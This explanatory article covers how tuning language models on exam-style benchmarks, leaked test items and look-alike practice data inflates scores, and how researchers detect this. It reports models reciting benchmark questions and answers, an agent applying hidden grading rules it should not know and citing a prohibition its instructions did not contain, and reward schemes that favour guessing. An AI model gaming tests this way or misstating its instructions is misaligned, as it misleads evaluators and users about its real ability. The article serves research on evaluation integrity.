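# How Tuning Language Models for Exam-Style Benchmarks Changes Their Everyday Behavior

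## Benchmarks, post-training and how one comes to shape the other

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, they feed it a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given only a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers guide post-training by scores, which come largely from exam-style benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong.

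Few laboratories describe their post-training in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and results for its Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The recipe is now two years old, but it shows each stage clearly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers; Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts for this. In preference tuning, they take two answers to the same prompt and train the model toward the one that people, or a model of people's judgments, rated higher. Tülu 3 used 354,192 such comparisons. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used about 30,000 prompts. In this stage, the model writes its own answers rather than imitating supplied ones, and a program checks whether they are correct.

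In its simplest form, the reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise.

Tülu 3 gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer, and subtracted 10 from the reward of any response that hit the length limit before it ended. Training then pushes up the average of r − β·KL, where r is the reward, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted since the stage began, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the explanation, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number gets full marks, even though a clear one with a slip in the last line gets nothing. "I don't know" also gets nothing, which is why this kind of grading rewards guessing.

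### Three exam formats, and a request with no answer key

The best-known multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level questions. One is about GDP per person in the United States in 1850, at 2011 prices, with four options: about $300, $3,000, $8,000 or $15,000. In his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert says this question tests internet trivia more than intelligence, but grants that scores on such questions tracked knowledge from pre-training well. Evaluators can mark such a question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, or by letting the model write freely and using a program to extract its choice.

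Other benchmarks require a short answer that a program can compare with a key. GSM8K collects school word problems like this one: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have?" The answer in the key would be 9. MATH collects competition problems.

Code benchmarks grade answers by running tests instead of comparing them with an answer key. In a typical small task, the model might write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the grader would run it on a dozen lists, some with repeated values, and check each output. Newer versions give the model a whole software project and hours of work. Scores are often reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Lambert and colleagues reported pass@10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has a pass@10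 of 89% on that problem if the attempts are independent, but a person who asks an assistant for code usually looks at only one attempt.

IFEval brings the exam format closer to ordinary use. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs, but the program does not check whether the paragraphs are good.

Unlike exam questions, much of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key. For example, a tenant may need to reply today to a landlord who wants to keep the deposit over some scuffed paint. The reply has to be firm without souring the relationship, because the tenant still needs a reference from the landlord. A good reply depends on the local law, on tone, and on whether the assistant should first find out what the lease says. Two excellent replies might not share a sentence, so string comparison cannot grade them.

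### Routes from a benchmark into training

The crudest route is leakage, also called contamination, in which a benchmark's test items, or close copies of them, enter the training data. Knowingly training on test items and then publishing the score as a measure of ability is cheating, but a developer who never searches for overlapping text may train on them by accident. Researchers post test sets online, and developers train on what they find there. Test items also spread through datasets that developers share. Lambert lists three popular open datasets that the Tülu 3 team found contaminated: UltraFeedback with items from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), Evol-CodeAlpaca with items from HumanEval, and NuminaMath with items from MATH. The team removed the overlaps it found.

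Training on the test task is different. Many benchmarks come with a published training split, a set of similar questions set aside for practice, and using it is within the rules. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt states the convention in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set." The Tülu 3 team used all 7,473 GSM8K training questions and 7,500 from MATH in its RLVR stage. Lambert calls training on these splits rational for a laboratory that does not track those benchmarks, since the data are good.

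When a benchmark has too little training data, developers generate similar examples. For IFEval, Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 seed instructions covering the benchmark's 25 types of constraint, then had GPT-4o generate variations, each from the viewpoint of an invented persona. This produced 29,980 instruction–answer pairs. They used the same method to generate about 220,000 math problems and 35,000 coding problems. Math and code together made up about half of all the prompts in the SFT stage, while real users' conversations with GPT-4, from the WildChat collection, made up about a tenth. This is also ordinary practice, and the team had a sound reason for it, since targeted prompts did improve the targeted skills. But the team took its choice of skills, and in IFEval's case the list of constraints itself, from the benchmarks.

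A developer can also copy the benchmark's grading into the reward. During RLVR, the Tülu 3 team put the standard eight solved examples from the GSM8K evaluation before each training question, then extracted the final number from the model's answer and compared it with the key. For MATH, they reused the evaluation's own matching logic. These details matter because a formatting mismatch can take a model's score from 60% to near zero, according to evidence cited by Lambert. By 2026, training and evaluation increasingly shared the same code.

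| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (in the RLVR reward) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (in the RLVR reward) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (in the RLVR reward) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all twelve scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

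RLVR raised the three scores the team rewarded and lowered three of the others, all by small amounts. Lambert's lecture gives a standard deviation of 0.88 points for repeated runs of IFEval, measured on other models, so the 1.3-point gain on that benchmark is weak evidence of improvement. The GSM8K gain looks more reliable. In further experiments, Lambert and colleagues lowered β to let the model drift further, and average scores across the suite usually fell, which they call overoptimization.

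In the last route, which involves no training data, developers use benchmark scores to choose the data mix, the settings and the final version of the model. During the final RLVR runs, the Tülu 3 team examined a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that scored best on its development benchmarks. Lambert says that laboratories make every training decision this way and "hillclimb" on about 50 prioritized evaluations, making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the scores. Selection inflates a score even when no test item has leaked. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and IFEval scores vary by that same 0.88 points. The highest of the ten scores will then be, on average, about 1.4 points above the checkpoints' true level, and the developer will announce that inflated score.

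All developers use benchmark scores to guide their decisions, and it would be odd to call this cheating, but readers of the results need to know which benchmarks developers used this way. The Tülu 3 team split its evaluations into a development suite, which guided decisions, and a held-out or "unseen" suite, whose scores it did not look at until development was over. According to Lambert, no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it optimized for, so an outsider cannot tell them apart on a launch chart.

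### Why developers take these routes

Launch announcements give developers one reason to prepare their models for benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tabulates the benchmarks used in recent commercial releases. MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, appears in eight of the ten releases from August 2025 to March 2026, and the two exceptions are both versions of xAI's Grok. Hardt notes that chief executives cite their MMLU numbers to shareholders. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Markup for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with earlier ones. If a developer doesn't prepare its model for these tests and its rivals do, its model will look worse than it is.

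Buyers and regulators read benchmark scores too, though how much weight buyers give them is less clear. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford review of 445 benchmarks, notes that regulation increasingly refers to benchmarks and gives the EU's AI Act as an example. It also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests when comparing models. Lambert thinks the scores have lost much of their influence among the leading models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were very close, and people learned which one suited them by using both.

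Even if nobody published benchmark scores, labs would have a reason to train on tasks with checkable answers, because grading them is cheap. An RLVR run in the Tülu 3 recipe requires grading about 100,000 responses. A program that compares numbers does this for almost nothing, while a person spending one minute on each would need about 40 working weeks. A learned reward model, trained to predict human preferences, also costs less than a person, but when the Tülu 3 team added such a model's scores to the verifiable reward, the results were noisier and the GSM8K score was lower. Ease of grading also shapes which benchmarks exist. The blogger shash42 observes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to collect and fast to verify automatically, which often cover only a narrow part of the ability the benchmark is named for. The tenant's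 letter is missing from both the exam and the RLVR stage because it is hard to grade automatically.

### Two accounts of the result

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this influence in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025. He was puzzled that models did very well on hard evaluations and yet, when a user asked for a bug fix, introduced a second bug and then brought back the first. He suggested that this happens partly because the teams that create new reinforcement learning tasks at AI companies take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to, because they want the scores to look great at release.

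Sutskever then compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second will have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every past contest problem and then generate more.

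The comparison does not show that the first student would have been a better programmer with less cramming, because the two students differ in talent as well as in practice. Sutskever said the second had the "it" factor even before those 100 hours. The story fits two different diagnoses. Practice for the exam may damage other abilities, or it may leave them unchanged while the score rises. Sutskever offered his account of company practice as hearsay ("from what I hear") and the whole explanation as a possibility. The two remedies Patel drew out also differ. One was training on a wider range of tasks, and the other was finding a training method whose gains on each task carry over further to others.

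Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (16 October 2026), presents benchmarks as the "rulers" of AI because they both measure models and govern what the field works on. Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains the phrase. According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept locked away. Researchers instead put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. This should have ruined the results, but the rankings held up. Models that did better on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind the deep learning boom of the 2010s, also did better on other image datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over.

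That defense is weaker for language models. In the ImageNet era every competitor trained on the same data, but nobody outside the lab that built a language model knows what it was trained on. A worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it, in which case even the ranking is wrong. Hardt proposes giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo separates two uses of a benchmark score that people often confuse: guiding progress and certifying that a system is ready for use. Developers need guidance every day, and the Tülu 3 team could hardly have worked without it. Anyone deciding whether to ship a tuned assistant, or to rely on one, needs something closer to certification, which a higher score does not provide. They have to find out whether the gain is real or comes from leaked test items and lucky selection,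 and whether a real gain carries over to work unlike the exam. They also have to find out what else the tuning changed, such as the style of the answers, how well the assistant follows instructions, and how confident it sounds when it is wrong, and whether the people who use it are better off.

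## Checking whether test questions leaked into training

A developer who suspects that leaked test questions raised a model's score can search the training data for them. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they have to look for evidence in the model's behavior, such as its scores on new questions or the text it writes when its output isn't cut off.

### Searching the training data for the test

The standard search splits each test item into overlapping runs of words or tokens, often 13 long (13-grams), and looks for the same runs in the training data. It takes little compute and catches verbatim copies, such as those the Tülu 3 team found in three popular open datasets.

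A person still needs to check any matches. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a report on tuning one of Nvidia's models, lists matching 13-grams on 27 tasks of a benchmark named HANDBOOK.md. The matches were stock strings, such as field names and timestamps. The team recomputed the model's gain without those tasks, and it was still 11.0 points, with an interval of 7.4 to 14.9. Recomputing the gain is good practice because it measures how much the suspicious items affect the result.

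The search can miss test questions that have been reworded. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test items. Filters of the 13-gram type did not catch the paraphrases, and the model's scores rose to the level of GPT-4's.

Angulo and colleagues also describe exposure that involves no copy of the question. For example, a private genomics test might draw on published case reports that appear in ordinary web crawls, or a forecasting question might concern an event that happened before the model's training data ends. A text search finds nothing in either case. It also doesn't flag synthetic questions written to resemble the test, which are practice rather than leakage. An agent with tools can also find the answer during the test, for example in a code repository's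 version history. An evaluator has to read the transcript of the run to catch this.

### Writing new questions and altering old ones

If a model has memorized a test, it should do worse on a new test of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this using GSM1k, a set of new word problems written to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. This comparison doesn't require access to training data, but it is reliable only if the two tests are similarly difficult, and a lower score could result from either leaked questions or heavy practice on the format.

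New questions are also expensive to write, and they can leak into training data after release. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the cost of writing GPQA's 448 graduate-level science questions at over $120,000, or roughly $270 each. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark released in August 2024, was "increasingly contaminated" by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

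Altering existing questions is cheaper. Evaluators swap in synonyms, shuffle the options, translate the text or have a model write a variation. Sun and colleagues audited 20 such strategies on five benchmarks and ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first ran three leakage detectors to pick models that looked clean, then contaminated the models on purpose. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark into 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes. They judged each strategy by two measures, both of which compare results question by question:

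- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the altered version.
- Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

Comparing average scores on the original and altered tests isn't enough, because a model can get 60% on both while passing different questions on each. An unaltered test has perfect fidelity, meaning it measures what the original measures, but it may have poor resistance, meaning memorized answers can still raise the score. Replacing GSM8K with a history quiz might give excellent resistance, but the quiz wouldn't measure arithmetic. None of the 20 strategies for altering questions had significantly better resistance across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions alone, and none did well on both measures. So a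 good score on a paraphrased benchmark doesn't show that a model hasn't memorized the original.

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which applies the same idea to coding agents. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reran the comparison on two recent models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%.

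Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. But the altered tasks may simply be harder, since each added requirement is another chance to fail. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes no model known not to have seen the original tasks. If neither model had ever seen a DeepSWE task, and each failed the altered part in 18% of the runs it would otherwise have passed, K3.1 Pro would score about 69% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 62%, very close to their actual results.

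The origin of the tasks also makes accidental leakage less likely. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, DeepSWE's developers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never merged them into the public projects they concern. A company could still have practiced on the tasks after publication, but the drops alone are weak evidence that one did. Whatever their cause, the drops show that a DeepSWE score overstates how well either agent handles a small change in specification.

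### Letting a base model run past its answer

Qin and colleagues have much stronger evidence about base models. To test a base model, evaluators usually show it a few solved examples and a new question, then cut off the output once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the cutoff and let each model write until it reached a length limit. Base models tend to continue by writing more questions, but some of these models wrote out the benchmark's actual questions in order.

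When Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given problem 66 of HumanEval, it solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their official solutions. It also reproduced a typo in problem 67 ("examble"). In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were exact copies of test items, with the right answers.

The researchers counted a leak only when one generated item contained the full question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the reference answer, identical except for capitals and spacing. Paraphrases didn't count, and neither did working code that differed from the benchmark's own solution. The researchers also excluded the question they had asked and the solved examples they had supplied. They applied this rule to four public base models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, math, code and science.

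They then recomputed each model's score from a normal test run, marking every leaked item wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack = (sum of the scores on items with no detected leak) / (number of all items).

| Base model | Average as measured | Anti-Hack average | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% |
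| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. MiMo's losses are mostly in code, while ERNIE's also cover general knowledge, math and science. The other two models' small losses are partly an artifact of WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having been trained on it. The check therefore flags 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage but still mark the questions wrong, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points DeepSeek loses.

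The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on ability because it counts every leaked question as wrong, including any the model could have answered without having seen it. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21 to 17.21, but it could not have exceeded 20 because 80.1% of the items were counted as wrong. The published figures show that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the items with no detected leak, compared with 92% of the leaked ones, so most of its GSM8K score may reflect real skill at arithmetic. The gap is much wider on GPQA, where ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and only 50% of the others. The three other models scored between 48% and 51% on all of GPQA, so ERNIE's apparent lead there probably comes from recall.

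If the leaked items are dropped instead of marked wrong, ERNIE averages about 84 over the 20 benchmarks, still the highest of the four. That is probably too high, because many of the remaining items may also have been in ERNIE's training data even though it didn't reproduce them, and only 6 of the 164 HumanEval problems remain.

The Anti-Hack score has the same weakness. It is a lower bound only if leakage didn't help produce any of the answers that still get credit. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval questions with more tests and partly different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution, so it kept most of its credit there under the strict rule. When Qin and colleagues counted every recited question as leaked, whatever answer followed, ERNIE's average fell to 60.93. The leak is hard to dispute, but its effect on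 the average could be anything from about one point to well over 16.

Finding no matches doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test questions either. The MMLU runs stopped after 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few questions, while the GPQA runs had 4,096. The method also needs a model that will continue raw text, which rules out most commercial assistants. It is still worth running on a public base model before post-training starts, because test questions may have leaked into pre-training. A later rise on GSM8K may then partly come from the model getting better at producing answers it had already memorized.

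### Hidden grading rules in a tuned agent

Leakage during post-training is harder to demonstrate, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can be compared with its predecessor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of task domains. If the newer model has information about a benchmark that the older one lacks, that information probably came from post-training.

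In a November 2026 report summarized by Qin and colleagues, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for signs of leaked tests using Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a computer's command line and hidden tests grade the result. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while K3 never did. When a task file was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is better evidence of leakage than a drop in score, because harder tasks can also lower a score but would not make an agent follow a rule that its instructions contradict.

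Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read while working. K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 on 1 of 63 (1.6%). If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had the model list the instructions it had been given. The judge then found hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

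K3.1 Pro could have guessed some of these rules. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. The model listed all four ranges the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks give fairly standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. Another case is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction step and had a physical reason to take it. Its instructions didn't forbid the step, but the model declined to take it on the grounds that they did. Its submitted answer fell inside the range the hidden test accepts.

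A habit of guessing about graders would not by itself explain the difference between the models. The biotechnology company LatchBio reviewed 2,544 runs of the older K3 for *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* and found constant references to a "grader", even where none existed. Yet K3 almost never stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules. The edited task files suggest that K3.1 Pro remembered the rules, though the extra reinforcement learning could also have made it better at guessing.

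It is unclear how the model learned these rules. The text of the tests may have entered the training data, or Moonshot may have used the same tasks for reinforcement learning, with the tests supplying the reward. Either would be leakage. Its effect on the 65.7% that Moonshot reported for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also unknown, because an agent that recites a rule might have satisfied it without leakage.

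### How later training hides the traces

Tuned models seldom recite test items on request, so researchers have built detectors that check for unusual confidence, because a model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had themselves trained on test questions.

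Wang and colleagues added half the questions from each of six math and science benchmarks to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, with worked answers from a stronger reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.41% after SFT on clean data and 47.23% when the data included the benchmark questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 33.25% to 40.68%. Adding the questions only at the reinforcement learning stage made no significant difference, at least in the short runs they tried.

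Some detectors worked well right after SFT. Wang and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen question from the training data above a randomly chosen one the model hasn't seen. Random guessing scores 50%. The best detector, which compares the model with a reference model, averaged 89%, and several simpler ones averaged about 73%.

Wang and colleagues then trained the contaminated models on clean questions using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favors those that score above the group's average. The detectors kept getting weaker over the 156 steps of training, a short run by the standards of current reasoning models.

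After both models had the same reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.55% and the clean one 40.53%, so more than half of the original advantage remained. The contaminated model still retained the questions, but the gap between its confidence on seen and unseen questions had shrunk.

Further experiments ruled out the extra clean data as the cause and pointed to a part of the training objective that limits how far each update can move the model's probabilities. A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, did not hide the traces. The traces faded again when the researchers added importance weighting and clipping, which GRPO uses to impose this limit. Many reinforcement learning methods share these components, so ordinary post-training may unintentionally conceal an earlier leak.

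Detection failed even sooner when Wang and colleagues started with an advanced reasoning model and trained it on benchmark questions as the last step. Most detectors did little better than chance. The training had also made the model more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so its confidence was similar on seen and unseen questions. If one of these detectors finds no leak, that is therefore poor evidence that a finished reasoning model was not trained on the test questions.

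### Correcting a score with planted items

A developer who controls the training run can prepare for leakage. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose deliberately planting a few test items in the training data at known rates. The developer can then use the trained model's behavior on those items to estimate which other items leaked and what the score would have been without the leakage.

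The correction uses two estimates for each test item *i*. One is *m*, the probability that the item leaked, which comes from a confidence-based detector calibrated on the planted items. The other is *c*, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak, which comes from a second model's view of how hard the item is. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all items of

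m·c + (1 − m)·y.

Suppose the model correctly answers an item that has a 90% chance of having leaked and that a clean model would have a 40% chance of getting right. The item earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points. It would earn nothing under the Anti-Hack score and a full point under an ordinary score.

A simpler correction gives items less weight the more likely they are to have leaked, without estimating *c*. It works when leakage is random. But if the harder questions leaked, the easier ones get most of the weight and the corrected score is still too high. The calculation that puts ERNIE at 84 could overestimate its score for the same reason.

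Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on Hubble, a set of paired models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same ordinary data, but one was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, with each item repeated up to 256 times. The other model's score shows what the contaminated model should have scored. In simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, the full formula did best under many conditions, especially when the model had strongly memorized the items.

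The detectors did little better than chance on MMLU items that appeared only once in the training data, scoring between 0.53 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They were close to perfect on items repeated 64 or 256 times. A single copy inflates a benchmark score less than heavy repetition does, so the leaks that the detectors miss tend to be less damaging.

Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the simple detectors, and Wikipedia passages often worked in place of test items, so a developer need not plant any real test questions. Estimating *c* takes much more data. A bigger concern is that the correction may not work after post-training. The Hubble experiments used pre-trained models, and some of the detectors are the same ones that reinforcement learning weakened in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A developer would at least have to recalibrate them on the finished model, and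 may find that they no longer detect the planted items.

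## Separating practice on a test format from ability

A model can gain points on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions. Small base models tend to pick option A on a multiple-choice test whatever the question. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other sources can break that habit, and the MMLU score then rises even if the model knows no more history or chemistry than before. Practice may also teach the model something useful, but the higher score alone doesn't show whether it did.

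### Giving every model the same practice

One way to separate practice on a test format from ability is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them, a method called tune-before-test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this on 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers began to report practices that prepare a base model for tests at about that time. For instance, Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into pre-training, and the Llama 3 team chose its pre-training data partly by benchmark scores.

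To compare newer and older models at equal compute, the researchers fitted each model's accuracy *A* to

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where *C* is the compute used in pre-training, *r* is the score from guessing, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is how fast accuracy then grows, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The newer models' lead is θ, which came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

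Training every model on the same practice data shrank the gap between older and newer models to about half a point on each benchmark, which was no longer statistically significant. The practice data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models nearly caught up, some of them starting from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones gained little.

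The researchers also produced such a lead on purpose. After one pass through the practice data, older models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than untouched copies of themselves. After further practice for both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Leaked test questions could also have given the newer models a lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. In a "cloze" evaluation, the model sees no list of options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use this format. The researchers converted both to multiple choice and converted MMLU to cloze.

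| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models lead on ARC only when the prompt lists the answer options. Skill at multiple choice would explain this, whereas having memorized MMLU questions would not. That skill is also the better explanation for most of their lead on MMLU.

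The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 math problems probably teaches some math as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up by learning math the newer ones had already learned. The estimate is also less precise. The causal analysis puts the part of the newer models' GSM8K lead that practice doesn't explain at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a remaining lead of up to about 6 points. The causal interpretation also assumes that practice after pre-training has the same effect as practice during it, and that the models got enough practice to cancel out any earlier head start.

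Newer models can still be a good choice. The comparison holds compute fixed, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after similar pre-training compute, while being much cheaper to run. But once every model had practiced on the test format, the improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large.

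### Synthetic questions that resemble the test

The practice data for MMLU came from other benchmarks. Developers can now generate practice data much closer to the test, as the Tülu 3 team did for IFEval. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (ICML 2026), Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues studied what happens when training data resembles a benchmark without containing any of its questions. They trained models of several sizes on such data and compared them with models trained directly on the test set.

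Their measure, the Inflation Score, needs a second test that the developer has not prepared for and that draws on the same ability. It also needs a baseline model trained without the extra data. If *B* is accuracy on the benchmark and *H* is accuracy on the held-out test, the score is

Inflation = (B − H) with the extra data − (B − H) without it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the baseline model gets 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out test. After training on look-alike questions, it gets 75% and 62%. Its benchmark score rose 15 points but its held-out score rose only 4, so the gap grew from 2 points to 13 and the Inflation Score is 11. If training on a broader dataset had instead produced 68% and 66%, the Inflation Score would be 0, and the model would do better on the held-out test than the one trained on look-alike questions, despite its lower benchmark score.

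Unlike the GSM1k comparison, this one works even if the two tests differ in difficulty, because that difference also exists before the extra training and largely cancels out. It may not cancel out if one test is so easy that scores on it have no room to rise.

Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on data that resembles a benchmark's test set can inflate the score as much as training on the test set itself. A developer could therefore remove every copied question from the training data and still publish an equally misleading score.

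They then rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. In an invented example, a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 might become a factory that has 23 valves, fits 20 and orders 6. The arithmetic is identical, so a model that had learned to reason through such problems should do about as well on Factory-GSM as on GSM8K. Models trained on the look-alike data did substantially worse. This drop is a better sign of narrow learning than the drops on MaxxBench because the rewriting added no requirements.

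A common way to search for near copies of test questions is to compare their meaning with that of training examples, but this method did not detect this kind of training well. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity, though it was still imperfect. A gradient is the direction in which an example would change the model's internal numbers if the model were trained on it. If many training examples push the model in the same direction as the benchmark's questions would, the training is probably concentrated on that benchmark.

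An audit of 46 open-weight models found patterns like those in the controlled experiments, which showed that look-alike data can inflate scores. The audit is weaker evidence and can't confirm that such data inflated the released models' scores, because developers rarely release a copy of a model trained without the suspicious data.

### Training a separate model for each benchmark

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give AI agents the explicit goal of raising a model's score on one benchmark as far as they can. Each agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. A full round consists of 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks. Each run produces a separate model, which the researchers score only on the benchmark it was trained for.

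The official assistants in the table below are general-purpose models that their developers built from the same four base models. BFCL tests function calling, in which the model has to request an outside tool with exactly the right arguments.

| Benchmark | Base model, no training | Base model shown solved examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Trained by TrainExplorer (November 2026) | Official assistants |
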